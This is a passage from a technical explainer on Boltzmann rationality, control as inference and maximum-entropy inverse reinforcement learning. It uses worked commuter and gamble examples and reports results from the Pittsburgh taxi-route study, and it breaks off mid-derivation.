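# Boltzmann rationality as the inverse of control as inference

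## The softmax rule as a recipe for acting and as a model of choice

Boltzmann rationality is the assumption that a decision-maker chooses options at random, with probabilities that grow exponentially with how good each option is. The name comes from physics, where the Boltzmann distribution gives the probability of each state of a system as an exponential function of its energy. Researchers in machine learning, economics and psychology use the formula in two directions. In control as inference, an engineer starts with a goal and uses the formula to derive how a machine should act, by computing which actions are probable given that the machine behaves optimally. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an observer sees only the behaviour and uses the formula to infer the goal. The second use has spread to chatbot training, where developers infer what people want from which of two answers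 they prefer.

### States, actions, rewards and policies

Both uses take their vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the study of how a program can learn to act for reward. For example, a commuter chooses each morning between cycling to work and taking the bus. The *state* is her situation when she decides, such as being at home on a dry morning. Cycling and taking the bus are her *actions*. The *dynamics* are the probabilities of what happens next. If she sets off by bicycle under a cloudy sky, she might have an 80% chance of arriving dry. A *reward function* assigns a number r(s,a) to each state s and action a to measure how good the action is in that state. On a dry morning, cycling might be worth 2 and the bus 1. A *policy*, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state.

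In *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Levine (2018) uses the reward function to define the task, and solving the task means finding a policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy with the highest expected total reward. When the decision-maker can observe the whole state, at least one such policy involves no randomness, so the commuter following it would always cycle on dry mornings.

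### The softmax rule

The softmax rule gives every option some probability instead:

π(a|s) = exp(β · r(s,a)) / Σ exp(β · r(s,a′))

The sum runs over all available actions a′ and makes the probabilities add up to one. The number β is the rationality parameter. Dividing the probability of one action by that of another cancels the sum, and taking the logarithm leaves

log [π(a|s) / π(b|s)] = β · (r(s,a) − r(s,b))

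So the log-odds between two actions equal the reward gap times β. The commuter's gap is 1. At β = 1 the odds are e to 1, about 2.7 to 1, and she cycles on 73% of dry mornings and takes the bus on the rest. At β = 3 the odds are about 20 to 1, and she cycles on 95%. At β = 0 she picks each option half the time, and as β grows without limit, the probability that she cycles approaches 1.

The rewards affect the choice probabilities only through the gap between them, so adding 10 to both rewards does not change the probabilities. Tripling both rewards has the same effect as tripling β. Pitis (2026) concludes in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* that choices reveal only the product of β and the scale of the reward. If the commuter cycles on 95% of mornings, an observer cannot tell whether she has a strong preference that she follows loosely (a gap of 3 at β = 1) or a mild one that she follows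 closely (a gap of 1 at β = 3).

Engineers designing an agent usually divide the reward by a temperature α, while researchers modelling human choice multiply it by β, so α = 1/β. As α falls to zero, the agent's behaviour approaches that of ordinary optimal control. Levine notes that the temperature adds no generality, because a designer can always rescale the reward instead.

When actions have later consequences, the modeller also has to decide what to exponentiate. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a Boltzmann-rational policy as a softmax over optimal Q-values. An action's optimal Q-value is the expected total reward from taking it now and acting optimally afterwards. Other authors exponentiate the reward of a whole course of action, or a "soft" value that accounts for the agent's own later randomness. For a single choice without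 later consequences, like the commuter's, all three give the same probabilities.

### The forward and the inverse problem

The forward problem is to find the behaviour given a reward, and the inverse problem is to find the reward given behaviour. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) treats the first as a normative standard and the second as a descriptive model. Its *planner* is a function that takes a reward function and any limits or biases of the agent, and returns behaviour. Its *inverse planner* takes observed behaviour and returns the reward and the biases. The analyst must choose a planner beforehand, because the inverse planner is defined by inverting it.

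With the softmax rule as the planner, one expression serves both purposes. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the probability that a person with reward function r chooses option c from a set of options as a softmax over rewards. They then put the same fraction into Bayes' rule, the formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence:

P(r | c) ∝ [exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))] · P(r)

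Here P(r) is the observer's belief in r before seeing the choice. The fraction in brackets is a distribution over options when r is fixed, and a likelihood when the choice c is fixed. The likelihood measures how well each candidate reward function accounts for that choice.

Suppose an observer considers two hypotheses equally likely, that the commuter values cycling 1 more than the bus, and that she values it 1 less. He assumes β = 1. Each morning that she cycles multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by e, and each bus ride divides them by e. After three mornings by bicycle and one by bus, the odds are e² to 1, so he gives the first hypothesis a probability of 88%. If he had assumed β = 3, he would have given it 99.8% after the same four mornings, so his confidence depends on the β he chose before observing her.

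The denominator is the same for every action, so an agent choosing among actions can ignore it. But it changes with r, so an observer comparing reward functions has to compute it, and for that he must know what else the person could have done. Jeon and colleagues show why these alternatives matter with the example of somebody switching a robot off. Pressing the button has no obvious reward in itself. Once the observer adds the option of doing nothing, the press becomes a choice between the robot stopping and carrying on, and it counts as evidence that stopping was better. They also warn that an observer who has to guess the set of options may get it wrong and then infer the wrong reward.

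### Why an exponential?

Jeon and colleagues derive the rule from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, settling for an option that is good enough. They suppose that an observer knows only that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by an average of ε. Of the many probability distributions that fit this description, the observer picks the one with the greatest entropy, −Σ p log p, which is the most spread-out one. To find it, he maximises entropy plus β times expected reward. Setting the derivative to zero gives log p(a) = β · r(a) + constant, which is the softmax rule, with β chosen to make the average shortfall equal ε. For the commuter, β = 1 corresponds to an average loss of 0.27 per morning and β = 3 to a loss of 0.05.

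They conclude from this that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality are equivalent, which goes too far. A person who takes the first option above some threshold is satisficing in Simon's sense, but with three or more options, her choices can have the same average reward as the Boltzmann rule and quite different probabilities. An observer uses the entropy principle to fill in unknown probabilities, and a real person's probabilities can differ from the ones it gives.

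A second derivation comes from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, whose 1959 choice axiom implies independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. Pitis uses a slightly stronger version, in which the odds depend only on the gap in value, through some increasing function ψ. With three actions, the odds of a against b times the odds of b against c must equal the odds of a against c. If d₁ and d₂ are the value gaps for the first two pairs, then ψ(d₁) · ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂). The only increasing functions with that property are exponentials, which give the softmax rule. With only two actions, this constraint does not arise and any increasing function would do, so the axiom does not single out the softmax rule when a person compares just two options at a time.

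The axiom fails when options resemble each other. Gérard Debreu raised this objection in 1960, and it became known as the red bus/blue bus problem. Suppose the commuter's bus company paints half its fleet blue, and we count the red bus and the blue bus as separate options, each worth 1. Under the softmax rule with β = 1, she now cycles on 58% of mornings instead of 73%, although the colour of the bus should make no difference to her. If she instead keeps cycling on 73% of mornings and splits the rest evenly between the colours, an observer who assumes the same rule will infer that cycling is worth 1.69 more to her than either bus, where he used to infer a difference of 1. Pitis gives the same example for a language model that chooses among eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The paraphrases together get about 91% of the probability.

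In *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location* (1978), the economist Daniel McFadden assumed that a household always picks the dwelling with the highest utility, but that the analyst sees only part of that utility and treats the rest as a random shock. If the shocks are independent across options and follow the Gumbel distribution (also called the extreme value distribution), for which the probability of a shock below x is exp(−e^(−x)), the choice probabilities take the softmax form, which economists call the multinomial logit. With two options, the one whose observed utility is higher by d is chosen if the other's shock exceeds its own by less than d. This happens with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), which is 73% for the commuter's gap of 1. A wider spread of shocks corresponds to a smaller β. Pitis cites a 1977 theorem by John Yellott that connects this account with Luce's. For independent,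 identically distributed shocks and at least three options, Luce's property holds exactly when the shocks are Gumbel.

McFadden thought the independence assumption implausible for dwellings that share features the analyst cannot see. He proposed a more general family of models with a parameter for how similar two options are. At one extreme of this parameter, the model reduces to the ordinary logit, and at the other it treats two equally good lookalikes as a single option, which would return the commuter's probability to 73%.

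McFadden's derivation and the satisficing one can give the same probabilities but imply different explanations of the commuter's choices, so how often she cycles cannot show which explanation is true. On the satisficing account, she makes a mistake on the 27% of mornings when she takes the bus, and a helpful assistant would talk her out of it. On McFadden's account, she chooses correctly every time, because something the observer cannot see, such as a headache or a parcel to carry, makes the bus better on those mornings.

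Luce's axiom and McFadden's shocks are testable claims about people. An experimenter can add an option and check whether the odds between the old ones hold. The entropy argument is a rule for an observer with little information, but it becomes a claim about people once the observer relies on the exact probabilities it gives. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that the softmax is only one plausible model of noisy choice, since other random shocks to utility give other rules, and argues that inferring people's values accurately will take richer models of bounded rationality. McFadden remarked in *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976) that analysts can use, or misuse, the logit formula without any theory of choice behind it.

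For a machine, the rule is a design choice. Pitis says that, unlike Luce, he uses the axioms to constrain what an agent should do. He adds an axiom that an action's probability depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were unavailable. From this he derives a bonus for entropy, which he interprets as the value of being able to choose. The designer then decides whether to build an agent that values its own ability to choose. Pitis concedes that the theorem does not explain why choice should be valuable.

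### Two lineages

The two uses developed in separate fields. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, contrasts a "control culture", which takes the objective as given and tries to compute a good policy, with an "inference culture", which tries to recover preferences from data. The labels can mislead here, because control as inference belongs to the control culture. Its practitioners infer an action rather than preferences.

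Levine traces the control line to Rudolf Kalman, who described in 1960 how a method for estimating hidden quantities from noisy measurements also solves control problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. In that special case, though not in general, the softmax-style policy is centred exactly on the best deterministic one. Emanuel Todorov defined a wider class of tractable problems in 2006 by treating an action as a direct choice of the next state. Marc Toussaint planned by passing messages through a probabilistic model in 2009, and Hilbert Kappen reached the same framework from continuous-time physics in 2011. None of this work required the formula to describe how people actually choose.

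The other line runs through psychology and economics. McFadden recalled in Access Magazine that he had drawn on work by Thurstone, Marschak and Luce when he turned random utility into a practical statistical method. According to the Nobel Prize's *Daniel L. McFadden* page, his work helped to predict how many people would use public transport. In 1987 John Rust extended the approach to decisions made over time, in a study of when Harold Zurcher replaced bus engines. Rust combined Gumbel shocks with the standard recursion for long-run value and arrived at equations that reinforcement learning researchers took up decades later.

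Brian Ziebart's work from 2008 to 2010 belongs to both histories. It used probabilistic methods from control to learn reward functions from people's behaviour, an approach called maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). By 2024, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, most IRL algorithms assumed that the people observed were optimal, Boltzmann-rational or maximising reward plus entropy.

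An engineer who assumes that her machine is softly optimal cannot be wrong, because she will build it that way, but an observer who assumes the same of a person is guessing. If the commuter takes the bus out of habit or because she misreads the forecast, the observer will attribute her choice to a weaker liking for cycling or a lower β, because the formula has no term for habit or misreading. The reward he infers may therefore reflect his own assumption as well as her preferences.

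## One probabilistic model run forwards to plan and backwards to infer reward

Levine builds the softmax rule into a probabilistic model of a whole sequence of decisions. The model contains states, actions and a variable for whether each step was optimal. Rawat describes the forward and inverse problems as two queries of this model. Both queries go wrong in the same way when outcomes depend on chance.

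### The optimality variable

The states, the actions and the dynamics p(s′|s,a), where s′ is the next state, describe what can happen but not what is desirable. Levine therefore adds a yes/no variable O for each step, the optimality variable, and ties it to the reward:

p(O = 1 | s, a) = exp(r(s,a))

A probability cannot exceed 1, so no reward can exceed 0. This is a mild restriction, because a designer can subtract the largest reward from all of them. The commuter's rewards of 2 for cycling and 1 for the bus become 0 and −1. If she can also walk, for a reward of −2 on this new scale, the probability that O is "yes" is 100% if she cycles, 37% if she takes the bus and 14% if she walks.

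No event in the world corresponds to O. Rawat calls the exponential a modelling assumption, which researchers chose because it leads to a policy that maximises reward plus entropy. Levine points out that one can delete O and weight each state-action pair directly by exp(r), as Ziebart did, and get the same results.

Before conditioning on O, each of the commuter's three actions has a prior probability of one third, regardless of reward. Conditioning on O = 1 gives the probability of each action given that the step was optimal. Bayes' rule multiplies the priors by 1, 0.368 and 0.135, then divides by the sum of the products. The resulting probabilities are 0.665 for cycling, 0.245 for the bus and 0.090 for walking, the same as under the softmax rule with β = 1.

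### From backward messages to soft values

For a sequence of decisions, Levine conditions on O = 1 at every step. The probability of a trajectory τ, meaning a full sequence of states and actions, is then

p(τ | every O = 1) ∝ [p(s₁) · Π p(s′|s,a)] · exp(Σ r(s,a))

The bracket contains the probabilities of the starting state and of every transition. If the dynamics are deterministic, the bracket is the same for every possible trajectory from a given start, so their relative probabilities depend only on total reward.

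A policy requires the probability of the next action, and Levine gets it from *backward messages*, which he computes from the last step to the first. The message m(s,a) is the probability that this step and all later ones are optimal if the agent takes action a in state s and picks its later actions at random from the prior. At the last step, m(s,a) = exp(r(s,a)). At earlier steps,

m(s,a) = exp(r(s,a)) · Σ p(s′|s,a) · m(s′)

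where m(s′) is the average of the messages for the actions available in s′. Dividing m(s,a) by the sum of the messages for all actions in s gives the policy. The earlier steps drop out, because the current state already contains everything about the past that affects the future.

For example, suppose the commuter chooses between cycling (0) and the bus (−1) in the morning and also has to get home. If she cycled in, she can ride back uphill (−1) or leave the bicycle behind and take the bus (−3). If she came by bus, she can take the bus back or accept a lift from a colleague, both worth −1. The average message for the evening is 0.209 after cycling and 0.368 after the bus. Multiplying by the morning's factors of 1 and 0.368 gives 0.209 for cycling and 0.135 for the bus, so she cycles in on 61% of mornings.

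Taking logarithms turns the messages into values. Let Q(s,a) be the logarithm of m(s,a), leaving out a constant from the uniform prior that is the same for every action. With deterministic dynamics,

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s,a))

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

In ordinary planning, the value of a state is the largest Q among its actions. Here the logarithm of a sum of exponentials replaces the maximum, so V is called a soft value. For rewards of 0, −1 and −2, the maximum is 0 and the soft value is 0.41. The two are nearly equal when one action is far better than the rest.

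The soft value also equals the highest attainable sum of expected reward and entropy. The commuter's softmax policy over her three options has an expected reward of −0.42 and an entropy of 0.83, which add up to 0.41. If she always cycled, both would be 0.

The entropy term also influences which states the agent moves towards. If the commuter plans her evenings optimally, her day is worth −1 when she cycles in and −2 when she takes the bus, and she would cycle on 73% of mornings under a softmax over those optimal Q-values. Under the soft-optimal policy she cycles on only 61%, mainly because taking the bus in leaves her with two equally good ways home, which adds log 2, or 0.69, to the value of the evening compared with having only one.

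Designers sometimes want this effect. Levine cites a four-legged robot that Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues rewarded for speed in any direction. An ordinary optimal policy would run in one arbitrary direction, whereas the soft-optimal policy runs in all directions with equal probability. This makes the soft-optimal policy a better starting point for training on a more specific task.

### Inferring reward from demonstrations labelled optimal

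To invert the model, Levine treats p(O = 1|s,a) as the unknown. The data are sequences of states and actions from a person's demonstrations, with O set to 1 at every step. An observer writes the reward as a function with adjustable parameters, such as a weighted sum of travel time and cost, and looks for the parameters that make the person's actions most probable. The observer has to compute the soft values and the policy for each candidate reward before comparing it with the data.

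In the one-step example, he needs only logarithms. If the commuter cycles, takes the bus and walks with frequencies 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, then log(0.665/0.245) = 1 and log(0.665/0.090) = 2. He learns that cycling is worth 1 more than the bus and 2 more than walking. But rewards of −3, −4 and −5 would produce the same frequencies, so he cannot recover the constant. (With several steps, more than a constant can be lost.)

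Cycling has a 100% chance of being optimal under the first set of rewards and a 5% chance under the second. An observer with records of both optimal and non-optimal mornings could tell the two sets apart by counting how often cycling was optimal. But the demonstrations contain only mornings labelled optimal, so they reveal the ratios between the actions' probabilities of being optimal, not the actual values.

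Nobody can observe O, so the observer supplies the label himself. Suppose the commuter is distracted on a third of mornings and picks one of her three options at random, which is how the model describes an action when O is unknown. Her frequencies become 0.555 for cycling, 0.274 for the bus and 0.171 for walking. An observer who labels every morning optimal infers that cycling is worth 0.70 more than the bus and 1.18 more than walking, when the true gaps are 1 and 2. A lower β cannot account for this error, because it would shrink both gaps by the same proportion, and the second shrinks by more than the first.

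The uniform prior causes a similar problem. Levine assumes it without loss of generality, because a designer can absorb any other prior into the reward by adding the logarithm of each action's prior probability. An observer therefore can't distinguish habit from reward by watching behavior alone. Suppose the commuter's true rewards are 0 for cycling and −1 for the bus, but her habits give the bus a prior probability of 80%. She will cycle on 40% of mornings. An observer who assumes a uniform prior will conclude that she values the bus 0.39 more than cycling, when she actually values it 1 less.

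In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) replace the optimality variable with an event that a user wants to happen. They point out that standard IRL assumes the demonstrator brings the event about at every step. One could instead assume that she wants it to happen at one particular time, or at least once.

The choice can greatly change the inferred reward. Suppose the commuter wants to swim at least once each weekend, on either day. Over a year, she swims on both days on a third of weekends, only on Saturday on another third, and only on Sunday on the rest. An observer who assumes that she aims for the event every day sees her swim on two thirds of weekend days, and infers that the reward for swimming is log 2, or 0.69, higher than for staying at home. If he assumes instead that she needs the event once per weekend, he can fit the same record by making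 the event certain when she swims and impossible when she does not, which makes the difference in reward infinite.

He could discover the mistake by looking at whole weekends. The first assumption predicts that she will stay home both days on one weekend in nine, but she never does. If he knows only the overall share of days on which she swims, both assumptions fit.

Fu and colleagues compared the every-step and at-least-once versions on a simulated throwing task, using the same event probabilities for both. The average distance from the target was about the same (0.59 and 0.61), but the at-least-once version's best distance was smaller (0.25 compared with 0.36). This is weak evidence of a difference, because there were five trials and the best distances had spreads of 0.20 and 0.21.

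They also learned the event probabilities from examples. For a simulated four-legged robot crawling to a goal 3 metres away, they supplied 500 states in which it had succeeded. With the every-step version of their method, the robot finished 0.64 metres from the goal on average, compared with 2.71 metres with a classifier trained in advance to recognise success. The user knows that the event happened in each example, whereas an observer of the commuter has no evidence that any of her mornings was optimal.

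### Exact inference and luck

When the dynamics are random, the logarithm of the backward message is no longer the reward plus an average of future values. It becomes

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + log Σ p(s′|s,a) · exp(V(s′))

The formula averages the exponentials of the values and then takes the logarithm. The best outcome dominates that average, even if it is improbable and the alternative is terrible.

Suppose an agent chooses between a safe action worth −1 and a gamble that ends at 0 or −10 with equal probability. The gamble's mean is −5, but exact inference gives it a score of log(0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · e⁻¹⁰) = −0.69. This is higher than −1, so the agent takes the gamble 58% of the time. Changing the bad outcome from −10 to −1,000 makes almost no difference, because the score cannot fall below log 0.5. If the good outcome had a probability of only one in a thousand, the score could not fall below −6.9,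 and the agent would prefer the gamble to a certain −8 however bad the bad outcome was.

Bayes' rule gives the correct posterior here, but that posterior is no use for planning. If the agent picks at random in 200,000 runs, half of them safe and half gambles, about 36,800 of the safe runs have O = 1. So do all 50,000 of the lucky gambles and about two of the unlucky ones, which means 58% of the runs with O = 1 are gambles. Conditioning on O = 1 discards nearly all the runs in which the gamble went badly, but an agent that is about to gamble cannot rule out a bad outcome.

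In the runs that remain, the fair coin lands on the winning side 99.995% of the time. Levine describes the resulting agent as believing it can control the dynamics as well as its own actions, and as being penalised for departing from the true dynamics. The penalty for turning a fair coin into a near-certain win is log 2, which accounts for almost all of the gamble's score of −0.69. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this a "log cost" and illustrate it with a traveller who can take a long, safe path or a risky shortcut. If the reward at the goal is high enough, the model can make the shortcut arbitrarily probable.

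The problem also appears in systems without an explicit optimality variable. Rawat discusses Decision Transformers, which learn from recorded behaviour to predict an action from the current state and a desired total reward. The user asks for a high total to get good behaviour. Rawat reports that when Keiran Paster and colleagues tried this in a simple gambling problem in 2022, the system chose risky gambles over the best safe action. More data would not have helped, because a high total in the records can come from luck as well as from a good decision. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) still lists optimistic inference among the known challenges for such planning methods.

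### The same error in the inferred reward

Levine notes that this optimism carries over to inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose an observer watches a cautious person choose many times between a safe option and a gamble with even odds of a win or a loss. She takes the safe option with log-odds of 4, or about 98% of the time. The observer sets the win at 0 and the safe option at −1, and wants to infer how bad the loss is for her. To match her behaviour, the gamble has to score −5, but under exact inference it can't score below −0.69, however bad the loss is. With those two values fixed, the model can't represent anyone who takes the safe option more than about 42% of the time.

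The observer can still fit her choices if he raises the value of the safe option to at least 4 − 0.69 = 3.31. He can then subtract a constant from all the rewards to keep them below zero. At 3.31, he would infer that she values the safe option 3.31 more than *winning* the gamble. Given a choice between the safe option and a guaranteed win, he would predict that she takes the safe option at odds of 27 to 1. If her real values are −1 for the safe option and 0 for the win, she would choose the win at odds of 2.7 to 1.

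The observer has therefore mistaken her caution about the coin for a liking for the safe option itself. Data from the gamble alone would not reveal the mistake, because the fitted reward reproduces her choices there exactly. The observer would have to test the fitted reward on choices with certain outcomes or on gambles with different odds.

### Holding the dynamics fixed

Levine's repair is to stop the inference from changing the dynamics. He uses *variational inference*, a method that searches a restricted family of distributions for the one closest to a target. The target is the distribution over trajectories given that every O = 1, and the family consists of

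q(τ) = p(s₁) · Π p(s′|s,a) · π(a|s)

Only the policy π can vary. The starting state and the dynamics keep their true probabilities. "Closest" refers to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under q of log q(τ) minus the logarithm of the target. The dynamics appear in both logarithms and cancel, so minimising the divergence amounts to maximising

E[Σ r(s,a) − log π(a|s)]

which is the expected total reward plus the entropy of the agent's actions. Working backwards from the last step gives

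Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + Σ p(s′|s,a) · V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s,a))

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

These are the soft Bellman equations. They take a soft maximum over actions, which the agent controls, and an ordinary average over next states, which it does not. The gamble now scores −5, and the agent takes the safe action 98.2% of the time but still gambles about once in 56 tries. Rawat raises this as a limitation in safety-critical settings, where the entropy term gives even catastrophic actions some probability. Lowering the temperature reduces that probability, but never to zero.

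Variational inference is normally used when the exact answer takes too much computation. In the gamble, the exact answer takes one line of arithmetic, but it is wrong for planning, which is why the restriction is needed. Levine admits that it is a little unsatisfying to depart from simply writing down a model and conditioning on O. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* describes another correction, which adds an entropy term to the variational objective so that the inference maximises expected reward.

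With the repair, the observer can also interpret the cautious person sensibly. If the win is 0 and the safe option is −1, he needs half the loss to equal −5, so he infers a loss of −10. He no longer has to suppose that she prefers the safe option to winning.

The repair is clearly right for a machine, because the machine cannot influence the coin. Applied to a person, it adds the psychological assumption that she weighs outcomes by their true probabilities. Suppose somebody else takes the gamble 58% of the time. An observer using the repaired model infers that the loss is a mild −1.39. Under the unrepaired model, which uses exact inference, the same choices are compatible with almost any large loss, if she behaves as though the coin will favour her. If she is a wishful thinker who would be ruined by losing, the unrepaired model describes her better.

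### Maximum causal entropy

*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) reached the same equations from the observer's side eight years before Levine's tutorial, without needing an optimality variable. The observer records averages from the demonstrations, such as the average travel time and cost of a trip. Many policies would reproduce those averages, and the observer picks the one with the greatest entropy because it assumes the least beyond the data.

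Ziebart's earlier method, from 2008, measured the entropy of whole trajectories, which works when the dynamics are deterministic. With random dynamics there are two problems. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) points out that the trajectory distribution with the greatest entropy may not split into a policy and the true dynamics, so no agent in that world could produce it. The other problem arises even if the observer enforces the true dynamics. Gleave and Toyer split the entropy of a trajectory into two sums:

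entropy of trajectory = Σ H(next state | state, action) + Σ H(action | state)

The first sum measures randomness in the world and the second measures randomness in the agent's choices. An observer who maximises the total assigns extra probability to actions with unpredictable results. For example, suppose the person can take an action worth −1, or toss a coin and receive −1 either way. The toss adds log 2 of entropy, so the model predicts that she will choose it twice as often as the first action, although both are worth the same to her. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls this "bonus entropy" and warns that it can produce policies that seek out unpredictable parts of the environment.

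Unlike the optimism of exact inference, this bias arises even when no outcome is better than another, because the entropy bonus depends only on unpredictability. Exact inference scores the pointless toss at −1, the same as the plain action.

*Causal entropy* is the second sum alone. Each action's probability depends on what the agent knows when it acts, not on later states. Gleave and Toyer maximise the causal entropy subject to matching the recorded averages. They attach a multiplier θ to each average, which penalises missing it, and set the derivative with respect to the policy to zero. This gives the soft Bellman equations, with the sum of the multipliers times the recorded features in place of the reward. Levine confirms that the algorithm is identical to his variational one. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the method is also identical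 to the 2008 version when the dynamics are deterministic.

Gleave and Toyer show that maximum likelihood leads to the same multipliers when the reward is a weighted sum of features. In both methods, the observer raises a feature's weight if the demonstrations contain more of it than the current policy produces, lowers the weight if they contain less, and stops when the two amounts match. If the reward is a more complicated function, such as a neural network, the argument from entropy no longer applies. The likelihood method still does, and Gleave and Toyer say it seems to work well in practice.

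The two derivations interpret the reward weights differently. In Levine's model, the reward helps produce the behaviour, and the observer has to assume that the behaviour was optimal. In the causal entropy derivation, the observer assumes only that some averages are worth matching, and the reward weights are the multipliers that result from matching them. Gleave and Toyer write that the similarity to ordinary planning makes one "(somewhat) justified" in interpreting these multipliers as a reward. The calculation would produce them even if the demonstrator had no reward function.

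Both derivations also use the observer's estimate of the dynamics. Suppose the cautious person believes the gamble loses 90% of the time, while the observer assumes she knows it is a fair coin. If a loss is worth −5.6 to her, she takes the safe option with log-odds of 4, and the observer wrongly infers that a loss is worth −10 to her.

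## Taxi drivers' routes and three softmax models

Chance plays almost no part in where a driver's turns lead. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used recordings of taxis in Pittsburgh to infer what the drivers wanted from a route. They applied the softmax to whole routes, whereas other researchers who assume Boltzmann rationality apply it to single actions. An observer can infer different rewards from the same choices depending on which version they use.

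### The taxi data

Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. They fitted the traces to the road map and split them into about 13,000 trips wherever a cab had stopped for long enough. They discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy. They used a fifth of the remaining trips for training and the other 7,403 for testing.

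In their model, a state is a road segment and an action is a move onto another segment at an intersection. The network has over 300,000 states and 900,000 actions. Each trip ends at its destination and accumulates no reward after that. The reward of a route is a weighted sum of 22 features. These are the miles driven on each type of road, at each speed level and on roads with each number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind, from straight on to hard left.

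The weights are the same for every destination, so trips to different places all help to estimate them. They are also the same for all 25 drivers, so if half the drivers preferred motorways and the other half back streets, the fitted weights would be a compromise that matched no driver's preferences.

### From feature totals to route probabilities

Write f(ζ) for the feature totals of a route ζ and θ for the weights, so that the route's reward is θ · f(ζ). The recorded trips do not determine θ by themselves. If all the weights are zero, for example, every route is optimal. Ziebart and colleagues start from a condition that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proposed in 2004, that the model's average feature totals must equal the drivers' averages f̃. Of the many distributions over routes that meet this condition, they choose the one with the greatest entropy. The problem is then to

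maximise −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), subject to Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃ and Σ P(ζ) = 1

Setting the derivative for each route to zero, as in the entropy derivation of the softmax rule, but with the weights θ as multipliers on the feature totals, gives

P(ζ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · f(ζ)) over all routes to the destination.

To find θ, the observer maximises the probability of the recorded trips. The gradient of the average log-likelihood is

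f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ)

or observed feature totals minus expected ones. Suppose a driver can reach the airport by a motorway route with one left turn or a back route with three, and the routes are otherwise alike. She takes the motorway on 80% of trips, so she averages 1.4 left turns. With a weight of 0 on left turns, the model gives each route 50% and expects 2 turns. The gradient is −0.6, so the observer lowers the weight. At −0.6 the model gives the motorway 77% and expects 1.46 turns, which is still slightly too many. The weight settles at −0.69, where the model also expects 1.4.

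At every step of this search, the observer has to solve a forward problem. He needs to work out how somebody with the current weights would drive in order to compute the expected totals. He can't list all the routes, because their number grows exponentially with the length of the trip. Ziebart and colleagues instead work backwards from the destination, as Levine's backward messages do, to get the probability of each turn. A second pass follows these probabilities forwards from the origin to find how often the driver would use each segment. Multiplying these frequencies by the segments' features and summing gives the expected totals. The observer then adjusts the weights and repeats both passes.

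When the dynamics are deterministic, this search cannot get stuck at a local maximum below the global one. Ziebart and colleagues also saved time by comparing each recorded trip only with a fixed class of reasonably good routes, which excluded most loops.

Once the totals match, the model's routes have the same average reward as the driver's under any weights on these features. For example, they lose as much reward on left turns as hers do, whatever weight she gives them. This guarantee is useful to anyone who wants routes as good as a taxi driver's, but it holds even if the inferred weight of −0.69 is wrong, so it is no evidence that the weight is hers. It also covers only what the features measure. Ziebart and colleagues mention drivers who avoid a certain road at rush hour or a steep one in winter, and none of the 22 features could represent these preferences.

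### How well the model predicted routes

The researchers gave each model the start and destination of the test trips and compared its predicted route with the one the driver took.

| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Softmax over actions, most probable route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
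| Softmax over actions, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Softmax over routes | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The fastest-route model uses only the speed of each road and is not fitted to the drivers' routes. Maximum margin planning fits weights that make the recorded routes better than all alternatives by a clear margin, which may be impossible if the drivers are imperfect, and it gives no probabilities. The softmax over actions applies the rule at each intersection, using the cost of the best route after each turn.

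The softmax over routes did best on all three measures, and Ziebart and colleagues report that the differences were statistically significant. It beat the best alternative by about one percentage point in distance matched, and the fastest route by six. Its gain of 1.06 in log probability is larger in practical terms, making a typical trip about 2.9 times as probable. The paper describes the trips used in this comparison as training data in one place and as withheld data in another. A companion study, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), used the taxi data to predict a driver's next turn, route to a known destination, and destination given the first part of a trip.

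All these scores measure prediction. Nobody asked the drivers what they disliked about a road, so the study cannot show whether the fitted weights are the drivers' preferences or just numbers that reproduce their routes.

### Softmax over routes, actions and soft values

Researchers use the name Boltzmann for at least three models of a chooser. For simplicity, let β = 1.

- **Route softmax:** the probability of a whole route is proportional to exp(total reward of the route).
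- **Action softmax:** the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q*(s,a)), where Q* is the ordinary optimal value.
- **Soft-optimal policy:** the probability of an action is exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), where Q and V are soft values.

The soft-optimal policy is the one that control as inference produces, so an observer who inverts control as inference has to assume it. With deterministic dynamics, the route softmax makes the same predictions. Each action then has Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s′), and multiplying the probabilities along a route gives

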